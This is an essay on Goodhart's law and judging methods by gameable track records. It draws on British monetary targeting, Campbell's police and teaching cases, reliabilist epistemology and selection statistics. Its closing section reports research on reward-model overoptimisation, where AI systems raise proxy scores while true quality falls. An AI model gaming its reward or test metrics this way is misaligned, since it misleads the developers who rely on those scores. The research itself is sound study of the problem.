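# Judging Methods by a Track Record That Can Be Gamed

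## Track records, targets and Goodhart's law

A track record is a list of a method's observed results, such as a forecaster's hits and misses, a laboratory's findings that other laboratories could or could not repeat, or an AI system's scores on test questions. People use track records to decide whom and what to trust, usually after reducing the record to a single number. According to Goodhart's law, such a number tends to become less informative once somebody uses it for control, for instance by paying people according to it or setting it as a goal. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and began as a remark about the British money supply.

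### The money supply, 1970 to 1975

British officials in the 1960s thought the money supply was a poor guide to the economy. A government inquiry, the Radcliffe Report of 1959, had dismissed it. The historian Duncan Needham describes in *The 1981 Budget* how the Bank of England changed its mind. In October 1968 the Bank set up an internal group to test whether people's demand for money was stable, and in 1970 the group, with Goodhart as principal author, reported that it was. It found that demand responded to interest rates and that movements in the stock of money had come before movements in money incomes. At this point the Bankused M3, a broad measure made up of cash and bank deposits, only as evidence about the economy.

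Then the government began to base policy on it. In 1971, under a scheme called Competition and Credit Control, the government scrapped the ceilings on bank lending and planned to manage the money supply through interest rates instead. The following March, the Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by 20% over the year to accommodate the economic growth the Chancellor had promised in the Budget. The Bank and the Treasury made that forecast an unpublished target. M3 grew by 27%. For the next year they aimed for no more than 15%, but M3 grew by 25%. By December 1973, when officials in effect abandoned the policy, M3 had risen by 72%.

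In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Graham Hacche, a Bank economist, measured how badly the old relationship had failed. Hacche fitted equations to quarterly data from late 1963 to autumn 1971, predicting the money stock from incomes, prices, interest rates and the previous quarter's stock, then used them to predict the next ten quarters. If the relationship had held, about 95% of the outcomes should have fallen within two standard errors of the prediction (a standard error is roughly the equation's typical miss). Eight of the ten outcomes for M3 were above that range, while only two of the ten were outside it for M1, a narrower measure that covers only cash and deposits withdrawable on demand.

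The target was secret, so the banks could not have been fiddling the figures to meet it, as the popular version of Goodhart's law would suggest. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that the reform had also ended the banks' interest-rate cartel, and they now competed by raising deposit rates and keeping lending rates down. At times in 1972 and 1973 a company could borrow from one bank for less than another would pay on a deposit, so companies borrowed in order to deposit. This "merry-go-round" added to M3 without anybody buying or making anything, and Goodhart judged much of the rise in M3 artificial. One of the Bank's own controls made matters worse, because calling in "special deposits" to drain funds from the banks narrowed the gap between lending and deposit rates further and sped up the merry-go-round.

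It is less clear than the legend suggests how much of the breakdown was due to targeting itself. Hacche put most weight on the 1971 reform, and the M3 equation did better once it included the interest rate on certificates of deposit, which the big deposit banks had only just begun to issue in their own names. Goodhart had warned inside the Bank in February 1971 that the reform would make M3 misleading and M1 the safer guide. Since M1 leaves out the time deposits that the banks were bidding for, it would probably have remained more reliable than M3 whichever of the two the government had picked. The failure was also partly political, because the prime minister, Edward Heath, resisted the interest rate rises on which the scheme relied. Still, the government hoped to control the money supply through the reform, and the relationship that justified the reform broke down once it was in place.

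### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In the reference entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deep theory. Several countries had adopted money-supply targets in the early 1970s. Some weakening of the old statistical relationships was unsurprising after the oil shock, but the worst breakdowns seemed, oddly, to come in whichever measure each country had targeted.

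The entry links the law to the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that people adjust their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Most retellings leave out another of its points, that the authorities who set a target want to show they have met it and so may tolerate manipulation that lets them claim success.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from a 1996 chapter on accountability by Keith Hoskin, who had applied it to every measure. Her wording is much stronger than Goodhart's, replacing "statistical regularity" with "measure" and "will tend to collapse" with "ceases". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry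 from a group that teaches open research practices, gives a still broader version, in which measuring something inherently changes behaviour even without a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, concede that the term may now be ambiguous.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea by evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. This is now called Campbell's law, though Campbell reasonably spoke of laws in the plural, since the argument predicts that both the statistic and the work it measures will be corrupted, and the first can happen without the second.

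One of Campbell's cases shows how pressure to improve a measure can distort both the measure and the work it tracks. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could make the rate misleadingly high by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also raise it at the expense of justice by bargaining with a burglar caught in the act, who might get a lighter sentence the more old burglaries he confessed to. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, on whose work Campbell drew, believed that many of these confessions were to crimes the burglar had never committed.

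Campbell has a good claim to have come first. Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that he did, because versions of Campbell's law date from 1969. Campbell also presented a version of the 1976 paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's remark in Sydney. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), also earlier than Goodhart's remark, Jerome Ravetz described how skilled people with a complex or subtle task can serve their own goals at the expense of the assigned ones. This is close to the same idea, but it is not a law about measures.

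### Davies's objection

The writer Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks the popular version misses the point. Goodhart worked for a central bank and could hardly have opposed targets in general. He was writing about policies in which officials try to influence a quantity they can observe, hoping to move another that used to move with it. Davies sees no such problem when the target is what people care about. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a very good measure of progress against smallpox. Central banks have mostly given up intermediate targets and now target inflation itself. Davies concludes that people should target what they care about, even when a substitute is much easier to measure. On this view, "teaching to the test"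 is a misnomer, because the problem is a failure to test the outcomes one wants.

This seems right as history, and it refutes the claim that every target ruins its measure. It is less reassuring about track records. Nobody observes how often a method is right across all the cases it is meant for. People see the cases that somebody counted and infer the rest, so a track record is always a stand-in of the kind Davies warns against, even when it closely resembles the method's actual success rate.

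Direct targets have a further problem, because the person judging relies on reports of them. Solving crimes is close to what a police force is for, yet officers improved the figure by not recording complaints. A health official whose job depended on the smallpox count would face the same temptation. Davies grants that gaming is a broader problem than the one Goodhart encountered, so the dispute is partly about which problem should be called Goodhart's law. It is still reasonable to make a weaker claim than Strathern's, that a measure is likely to become less informative when people who can influence it gain from its rise, and that the risk is greater where they can change the measure without changing what it represents.

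### A rain forecaster

A town newspaper employs a forecaster who announces each evening whether it will rain the next day. Her *method* is whatever repeatable thing she does to reach an answer, such as reading pressure charts and applying rules of thumb. Scientific procedures and AI systems are methods in the same sense. Her *reliability* is how often the method gives the right answer over all the days it is meant for, whether or not anyone records the results. Her *track record* is her results on the days when someone did record them.

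A *metric* is a rule that turns the record into a number. The newspaper uses the simplest one, the percentage of forecasts that came true. The editor cannot see the forecaster's reliability and uses this percentage in its place, which makes the percentage a *proxy*. It also becomes a *target* once the forecaster's bonus depends on it.

Suppose 80 days out of 100 are easy and she gets 72 of them right. The other 20 are doubtful, with a front offshore, and she gets 10 of those right, so she scores 82%. The editor now offers a bonus for every point above 80. She can study the doubtful days until she gets 15 of the 20 right, which makes her more reliable and raises her score to 87%. Or she can call in sick whenever there is a front offshore. The paper then counts only the 80 easy days, so she scores 90%, but readers have no forecast on the days when they most want one.

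Calling in sick is a form of *gaming*, which means raising a metric without improving what it stands for. It raises her score more than study would and takes less work. Gaming does not require intent to deceive. If a clerk at the paper keeps the log tidy by leaving out the evenings when she sounded unsure, her score may rise in the same way, with everyone acting in good faith. The company treasurers on the merry-go-round were not trying to mislead the Bank of England either.

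Psychologists use "reliability" in another sense, which causes confusion. They mean the consistency of a measurement, or whether a test gives much the same result when repeated. Bathroom scales that read three kilos too high every morning are highly reliable in this sense, but always wrong. For a forecaster, reliability means being right, as it does in reliabilism, the philosophical theory that ties justified belief to methods that usually yield truth.

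### Evidence, reward and definition

The editor can use the 82% figure in three different ways. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people, training or selection push a metric upward, and it tends to increase from each use to the next.

The mildest use of a track record is as evidence. The editor considers the percentage alongside other information, such as how the forecaster works, which days went into the log, and whether the season was easy to forecast. If the log turns out to have gaps, the editor trusts the figure less. The forecaster therefore gains little by gaming the record, as long as the editor is free to discount it. Even this use is not perfectly safe, because an editor who hires the top scorer out of fifty applicants will tend to select for luck as well as skill, even if nobody has gamed their record.

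Once the forecaster is rewarded for her score, each point earns her money, no matter how she got the point. The reward also changes the editor's incentives, in the way that Goodhart noticed. An editor whose newspaper has advertised its 90% forecaster will not look closely at her sick days.

The strongest use of a track record is to define a good forecaster as one with a high percentage. On that view, her sick days are no objection to her 90% score, because a high score is what "good" means and there is no other standard by which the number could be misleading.

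Campbell admitted that his evidence for a link between a measure's use and its corruption was mostly anecdotal, but one of his comparisons illustrates well what can happen when a measure stops being only evidence and starts to determine rewards. Vote counting in Chicago had elaborate precautions and the census had few, yet people in the region suspected the voting figures and widely trusted the census. Campbell's explanation was that jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently.

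In a teaching experiment in Texarkana, another of Campbell's cases, private contractors treated the measure they were paid to raise as the definition of success. They gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a better score on that one test, so they had done what they promised. Campbell thought that such tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but the contractors had a financial motive to raise scores by other means.

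British monetary policy drifted in a similar direction after 1975. Bank officials knew that the link between M3 and incomes had largely gone, but one of the Bank's directors, Kit McMahon, still wanted a published target as "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck" on public spending. In March 1980 the next government's Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, announced a target of 7% to 11% for the growth of sterling M3, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament. Needham points out that this strategy relied on the effect targets might have on confidence and expectations, so the government had to hit them for it to work. Success now partly meant hitting the target, years after M3 growth had stopped being a dependable guide to inflation. A year after Howe's announcement, sterling M3 was growing well above the target range.

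Defining a good method as one that is usually right creates pressure to look right when an institution adopts the definition, substitutes the measured record for the real rate of being right, and rewards a good record with money or status. A philosopher who argues for the same definition in a seminar creates no such pressure, because nobody is being paid to look right. An institution that adopts the definition and rewards the record also gives up the grounds on which it could have refused to reward a method that only looks right.

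## Defining a good method by its reliability

Philosophers who define good thinking by how often it is right usually use a subtler measure than the editor's percentage. Their best-known theory is reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Others have defined science by the reliability of its results, or rationality by success in reaching one's goals. Goodhart's law applies less directly to these definitions than to a bonus scheme, but they have other problems.

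### Justified belief, science and winning

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979) observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning usually produce justified ones. He explained the difference by how reliable these processes are, since the bad ones often lead to error and the good ones mostly lead to truth. More reliable processes also produce better justified beliefs. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, and hurried, distant looks are wrong more often. Goldman did not specify exactly how reliable a process must be, but he did not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false.

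According to *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026), one attraction of the theory is that it clarifies how justification relates to truth. A drawback is that people may be unable to tell whether their own beliefs are justified. Vision is reliable in our world, but it would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, even for someone who had exactly the same experiences. Goldman also thought that reliability was not quite enough for justification. Suppose Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that his memories of being seven are inventions. If he goes on believing those memories, he is relying on a process that works, but Goldman judged him unjustified because he ignores evidence that he could and should have used.

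The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson applies a similar standard to science. He defines a statement as pseudoscientific if it concerns a scientific subject, is too unreliable to trust at all, and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents present it as the most reliable knowledge available. Science's function, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), is to provide the most reliable information currently available about its subject. Karl Popper had instead proposed a logical criterion, that scientific theories must be capable of conflicting with observation. Hansson objects that such criteria have limited scope because scientific methods change, and even randomised and blinded experiments were once new. Reliability can serve as a standard across very different fields, while specialists in each subject judge the individual claims.

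In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Larry Laudan proposed giving up the search for a definition and asking instead whether particular claims are well confirmed and particular theories well tested. The paper drew a series of replies and new definitions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* recounts, so the search continued. Laudan's proposal is still good advice for anyone reading a track record. If people ask how well researchers have tested a particular claim, a weak claim gains nothing from its field's good average.

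Self-described rationalists, members of an online movement for better reasoning, have a slogan that rationality is winning. Its sensible purpose was to stop people clinging to rituals of logic that got in the way of their goals. Some members reply that rationality and winning are not exactly the same, because people can win by luck, or by copying their neighbours and working hard, and good reasoners sometimes lose. They prefer to describe rationality as the study and practice of ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions. They also warn that success in life is slow and noisy feedback on whether somebody's thinking has improved.

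Success is still some evidence of good reasoning. Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, imagines a fan who studies the news and concludes that a basketball star will probably stay with his team. The star leaves. The fan may have read the evidence correctly and been unlucky, but a star is more likely to leave if the evidence pointed that way, so the fan should be somewhat less sure of having read it correctly. Suppose the fan was 70% sure that the evidence favoured staying, and thought the star had a 65% chance of staying if it did and a 40% chance if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the fan's confidence should fall from 70% to about 58%. The claim that success is evidence of good reasoning is much weaker, and easier to defend, than the claim that good reasoning is whatever turns out right.

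### What gaming leaves untouched

Reliabilists would have a good answer to a critic who used Goodhart's law against all these views, arguing that people judged by whether they are right will work at looking right. The rain forecaster who calls in sick on doubtful days raises her score without getting better at predicting rain. For reliabilists, the quality of her method depends on how often it is right, not on the score the newspaper keeps.

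Goldman had already distinguished three measures of a process's reliability: how often it has been observed to produce true beliefs, how often it does so in the long run, and how often it would do so in other realistic situations. People ordinarily make little effort to distinguish them because they assume the three roughly agree, but that assumption is unsafe when the track record can be gamed.

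Goldman also considered a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. He was unsure what to say about this case, but one suggestion was to count only a process's success in a "non-manipulated environment", where nobody arranges the world to fit the beliefs. A share tipster whose readers buy whatever he recommends is in a similar position to the wishful thinker, since his tips come true partly because he gave them. Goldman's suggestion would exclude the successes he produced this way.

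The answer protects the theory, but an institution can't reward reliability itself. The editor can pay only for a measured record, which the forecaster can game. Ordinary judgements face the same risk. In a later version of the theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), people observe how well processes have done, sort them mentally into approved and disapproved lists, and judge a belief by which list its process is on. Gaming the record doesn't make a bad process more reliable, but it can get that process onto the approved list.

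### Safe claims

Reliability is harder to defend as a standard when people can raise it by attempting less. If the newspaper announces that its forecasts are meant only for settled weather, the method no longer has to handle days with a front offshore. The forecaster's reliability really is about 90% now, even though she has learned nothing new.

William James pointed out in the 1890s that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims. A person who cared only about avoiding error could believe nothing, or only trivial claims such as "it will either rain tomorrow or not". Reliability is the share of beliefs that are true, so adding a group of beliefs raises it only if that group's success rate is above the current average. Anyone maximizing reliability would therefore keep only the safest group of beliefs and drop the rest.

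Imagine that a government funds a field as a science only if 90% of its claims replicate, meaning that other laboratories get the same result when they repeat the work. Replication is a policy target in real science too, but the rule and the figures here are invented. The field studies sleep, and for simplicity its claims replicate exactly when they are true. In a normal year its members make these claims:

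| Kind of claim | Made | Replicate | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known effects, measured again | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Known effects, extended to new groups of people | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| New causes and treatments | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 40 |

The field scores 80% and fails. If its members stop making claims about new causes and treatments, it scores 146 out of 160, or 91%, and passes. Its remaining claims are more reliable, and nobody has hidden or faked a result. But the field now misses 14 discoveries each year, one of which might have been a cure for insomnia.

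The rule has some merit so far. A new claim in this field has a 35% chance of being true, so researchers who announce such claims as findings will usually mislead people. They could publish them as conjectures instead, but if the field gets no credit for conjectures, few researchers in it will do the studies that turn conjectures into knowledge.

The rule is harder to excuse if the government raises the threshold to 95%. The field must then also give up 40 of its 60 claims about new groups of people, such as whether a treatment tested on adults works for teenagers. Of those 40 claims, 32 would have been true and 8 false. Whether the loss is worth it depends on how bad an error is compared with missing a truth, but the threshold is set without anyone considering this. If an error does *w* times as much harm as a truth does good, a claim is worth making when its chance of being true is above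 *w*/(1 + *w*). A claim with an 80% chance of being true is therefore worth making if an error does less than four times as much harm as a truth does good.

Reliabilists have recognized this problem. Goldman later also valued powerful processes, meaning those that produce many true beliefs. In *Esoteric Reliabilism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2019) calls a process truth-conducive only if it is both reliable and powerful. By this standard, the cautious sleep researchers have made their method more reliable but less powerful.

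Counting truths is not enough, though. The researchers could keep all their original claims and add 200 safe ones by confirming, in one town after another, that people who miss two nights' sleep feel tired. They would then score 360 out of 400, or 90%, and the field would have become both more reliable and more powerful. To rule this out, somebody has to decide which questions are worth answering, and they can't do that by counting true and false answers.

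Hansson's standard does a little better here because it is comparative. A field that offers no information about curing insomnia is not providing the most reliable information on it if anybody else has something useful to say. If nobody does, the omission doesn't count against the field.

A demand for reliability can also keep people from the truth. *Why No True Reliabilist Should Endorse Reliabilism* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn, 2020) gives the example of people who adopt whatever view of climate change suits their political group. This is an unreliable way to form beliefs, since different groups' views contradict each other. Yet presenting the science in a way that appeals to a group's values may be the only practical way to bring its members to the truth. Reliabilism implies that they should not form the true belief this way. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn conclude that anyone who became a reliabilist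 out of concern for truth should give up reliabilism and promote true belief directly.

In their view, reliability stands in for something else, as the editor's percentage stands in for reliability. That seems right, but it is a poor reason to stop using reliability. A person who accepts climate science out of loyalty to a group will accept the group's next opinion just as readily, and the process's low reliability warns of this.

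### Trying to be reliable

People can also become less reliable by consciously aiming at reliability, even if nobody is paying them or measuring their performance. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a reliabilist regards every rule for forming beliefs, such as deferring to recognised experts, as a means to truth. The reliabilist is therefore willing to drop a rule whenever something else would work better, but people are bad at telling when that is.

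The best evidence comes from statistical prediction rules, which are simple formulas that turn a few facts about a case into a diagnosis or forecast. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues reported nearly 100 studies comparing these formulas with professionals' judgement, and in virtually all of them the formula did as well or better. Professionals who use a formula selectively tend to do worse than those who always follow it.

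It is sometimes right to depart from a formula. If it predicts that a keen filmgoer will go to the cinema this week, but she has just broken her leg, one should ignore it. However, people think they have found such exceptions far more often than they have. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes found that this happened because people were overconfident in their ability to beat the formula by choosing when to follow it.

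In a simpler experiment, a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, in an unpredictable order, and the subject has to predict each flash. Rats settle on the more common color and are right 75% of the time. People try to get every flash right, so they tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials and red on the others, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

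Ahlstrom-Vij is a reliabilist and does not think this shows that reliabilism is false, because a criterion of success need not be a guide to action. Henry Sidgwick made the same point about utilitarianism in the nineteenth century: the standard that makes actions right need not be what people consciously aim at. Derek Parfit later added that a theory can be the best even if people would do better, by its own standard, not to believe it. A doctor who follows the formula simply because that is how one makes a diagnosis may be more reliable than a colleague who keeps asking what would be most reliable in this case.

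Somebody still has to choose the formulas and notice when they stop working. Ahlstrom-Vij would leave this to an enlightened few, who would know that reliability is the real standard but keep quiet about it. Everyone else would treat good rules as fundamental. He argues that the few would be safe from overconfidence because competent people tend to judge their own abilities more accurately. This is the least convincing part of the argument, since the professionals who did worse than the formulas included clinicians, bank officers and criminologists. Expertise probably doesn't offer much protection.

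Secrecy also seems unnecessary. A hospital could tell its doctors that the formula usually does better than they do, and require a written reason whenever they depart from it. That would set a standard for how they work as well as for their results. Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that knowing the evidence is enough, since people who accept that a rule is reliable still think they can beat it. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth concluded in a review that financial incentives "sometimes improve performance, but often don't". Detailed feedback does reduce overconfidence, but people have to study graphs of their own accuracy and answer questions about what the graphs mean. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this is impractical, partly because people outside experiments rarely have records of their past judgements, though a hospital that logged every departure from the formula would have them.

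### Which cases the record covers

Suppose the newspaper's forecaster predicts a dry day tomorrow, with a front offshore. Before the bonus scheme she was right on 82% of all days, 90% of easy days and 50% of doubtful ones. Tomorrow is a doubtful day, so the 82% and the 50% both describe her record on days like it, but a reader relying on the 50% would have much less reason to trust the forecast. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A process belongs to many classes, broad and narrow, and each class can have a different success rate.

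Goldman noticed the problem in 1979. If one keeps narrowing the class until it contains a single case, the process is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later illustrated the problem with Smith, who looks out of the window one sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near the house. Smith has used perception, vision, and the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and it seems arbitrary to pick any one of these as the process whose reliability matters.

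The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One uses psychology to identify the procedure that the mind actually uses, then narrows the class until no further division would change the success rate. Critics object that this either fails to pick out a single class or makes "reliable" mean no more than "true". Other philosophers rely on common sense, because people tend to agree on what to call a process. In an experiment by Jönsson, people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and largely agreed on how to describe what the characters had done. The more reliable they thought a process was, the more justified they thought the belief. Goldman recently replied that the problem arises everywhere but seldom stops anybody from judging reliability. For example, a friend who watches Geraldine sink 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable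 without being able to say exactly what it is.

These replies may be enough for a theory of what people mean by "justified", but they help less with a track record, because a person with something to sell can choose the class of cases that looks best. The forecaster can truthfully advertise that she is right 90% of the time in settled weather, even if a rival newspaper is also right that she does no better than a coin toss when it matters.

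The psychological reply is partly right for a reader deciding about tomorrow. A front offshore affects her success rate, so the 50% is more relevant than the 82%. But the 50% comes from only 20 days and has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the 82% over 100 days. Her true rate on doubtful days could easily be 35% or 65%. The more closely a class resembles the case being judged, the fewer results it usually contains.

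The definition of reliability also doesn't determine how far back to look, a difficulty Frise raised in 2018. Weather forecasting has improved over the last twenty years, so a forecaster's long record may understate how good the forecasts are now, while a short one contains few cases.

### A gauge that checks itself

A track record can also be worthless if the method being judged is used to determine which of its own answers were right. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without any evidence that it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then counts this as a case in which the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

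If the gauge works, every step of her reasoning uses a reliable process, since her eyesight, the gauge and ordinary inference are all reliable. Simple reliabilism therefore seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, even though she has never checked the gauge against anything else. This kind of reasoning is called bootstrapping.

Stewart Cohen pointed out that this problem arises not only for reliabilism but for any theory that lets people gain justified beliefs from a source before they have reason to think it reliable. Forbidding this also creates a problem, because people would have to establish that their eyesight was reliable before they could justifiably believe anything they saw, and it is hard to say how they could do that.

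One proposed solution is to reject "no-lose investigations", which could never have counted against the hypothesis. Roxanne's method would give a perfect record whether the gauge worked or was stuck on "full", so by Bayes' rule she has no reason to change her mind, however many readings she collects. The fan in Bronfman's example was in a better position, because the star's decision could have gone either way and did not depend on the fan's prediction.

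Roxanne could check the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank or driving until the car stops. Each check still involves assumptions, about the dipstick or the engine, but it could show that the gauge was wrong. The sleep researchers may need such a check too. The example merely stipulated that their claims replicated if and only if they were true. If all their laboratories use the same monitor, and it records lying still as sleep, they can replicate one another's false results for years.

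Hansson's definition needs an outside check for a similar reason. It leaves the judgement of reliability to the experts in each subject, and astrologers consider themselves the experts on astrology. One remedy is to require that a field fit into the network of established sciences, which George Reisch proposed as a criterion of science in its own right. Astrologers would then have to reconcile their claims with astronomy and psychology, whose practitioners do not rely on astrologers to judge their results.

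## Selecting high scores and choosing which results count

A record that people notice only because it is high can mislead them, even if an independent checker has verified every answer in it. An editor who hires the top scorer of fifty applicants gets a forecaster whose record overstates her skill, even though all fifty reported every result honestly. This effect is usually mild, but it becomes serious when errors are occasionally enormous or when the people being judged can choose which results enter the record.

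### The top scorer out of fifty

Write a score as M = G + e, where G is true quality and e is error, such as luck with the weather. Measure both from their averages, so that zero means average, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve). The best estimate of quality, given the score, is then

E[G | M] = r²M

where r² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in quality.

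To see why, let quality G have variance a and error have variance b, so that the score M has variance a + b. Let k = a/(a + b). The covariance of G − kM with M is a − k(a + b), which is zero. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the expected value of G − kM is zero whatever the score. Expected quality given the score is therefore kM. The correlation r between quality and score is a/√(a(a + b)), or √k, so k = r².

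Suppose the average applicant is right on 80% of days. True skill varies between applicants with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and luck adds variation of the same size, which is about right for a record of 180 days. Skill then accounts for half the variance in scores (r² = 0.5). The best of fifty scores averages about 9.5 points above the mean, or 89.5%. Half of that lead is luck, so the editor should expect the new forecaster to be right about 85% of the time. When her score drops next year, the editor may wrongly conclude that she has stopped trying.

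She was still the right person to hire, because nobody else on the list has a higher expected skill. She is probably almost 5 points better than the average applicant. An editor who could see true skill directly would gain only 2 points more, since the most skilled of the fifty would on average be right about 87% of the time.

The ranking itself needs correcting only when some records are shorter than others. An applicant who was right on 88% of 500 days is a better choice than one who was right on 92% of 50 days. Luck accounts for much more of the shorter record, and the formula gives the two applicants expected skills of about 86% and 83%.

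### Errors with heavy tails

These results depend on errors following a bell curve, in which very large errors are so rare that an extreme score usually reflects substantial quality as well as luck. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur far more often. Errors in a percentage of correct forecasts are limited because the percentage cannot exceed 100, but profits and citation counts have no upper limit.

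A hypothetical bank ranks 5,000 traders by their profit for the year. Skill adds at most £1 million to a trader's profit, and ordinary luck changes it by a similar amount, but about one trader in a thousand makes a gamble that pays £100 million. The top five traders will then be gamblers. If gambling is unrelated to skill, they are no better on average than five traders picked at random, and if weak traders gamble more, the top five are worse than average. The traders just below them, with profits of £2 million, are probably very good.

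El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved several results of this kind. They modelled each candidate's score as true quality plus an independent error, and studied how the average quality of the selected candidates changes as selection gets stricter. When quality and errors are both normally distributed, it keeps rising. When quality is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, it rises to a plateau. With the same spread of quality but power-law errors, which have much heavier tails, it rises and then falls back to the average for all candidates. They call it weak Goodhart when further selection is useless, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful.

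They also estimated how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, which most people would consider excellent, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from a simple model and are not a rule for hiring, but they show that a high overall correlation is weak evidence that the very top scores reflect quality.

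Heavy-tailed errors do less damage if quality is heavy-tailed too. If a few of the bank's traders really were worth £100 million a year, and lucky gambles of that size were much rarer than such traders, the top of the list would be an excellent place to find good traders.

The worst cases arise when error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed one in which errors have the same mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but heavier tails among worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the expected quality of those selected falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption more generally. If c is the covariance between quality and error, the r² in the normal case becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assumed that quality varies more than error, which keeps this fraction positive.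 Without that assumption, it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, expected quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score, even though every variable is normally distributed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also found an example in which quality falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, so the danger cannot be judged from the weight of the tails alone.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these theorems to general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down exactly what people want from such a system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or know in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and call for a principled limit on how hard developers optimise. They are right that nobody knows where the harm starts, but it is less clear that harm is the default,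 because the theorems cover particular distributions and mostly describe what happens in the limit, which may be far beyond how hard developers actually optimise.

### Four variants, and what happened to reward models

Errors are only one reason why selection on a measure disappoints. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as with the fifty applicants. No inexact measure can avoid this.
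- Extremal: the measure tracked the goal over the range that people had observed, but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- Causal: somebody acts on the measure and changes its link to the goal. If a teacher trains pupils in exam technique, scores on two different tests will have less in common than before.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the measure. The forecaster who calls in sick on doubtful days belongs here.

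The best measurements of the first two variants come from reward models. A reward model is an AI system trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use its scores to train other systems or to choose among those systems' answers. In best-of-N selection, a system writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the early experiment that most later work builds on. Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and checked them against the gold model. As selection grew stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, the gold score followed the curve d(α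 − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. They fitted this curve using N up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Luck alone could not explain the fall, because the gold score would have kept rising if the errors were normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even when extra length no longer helps.

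Later researchers have found such declines less common than the theorems might suggest. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that heavy-tailed errors allow a system to earn an arbitrarily high reward without becoming more useful than it was before training, even if developers penalise it for straying from its original behaviour. But the scores of the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed.

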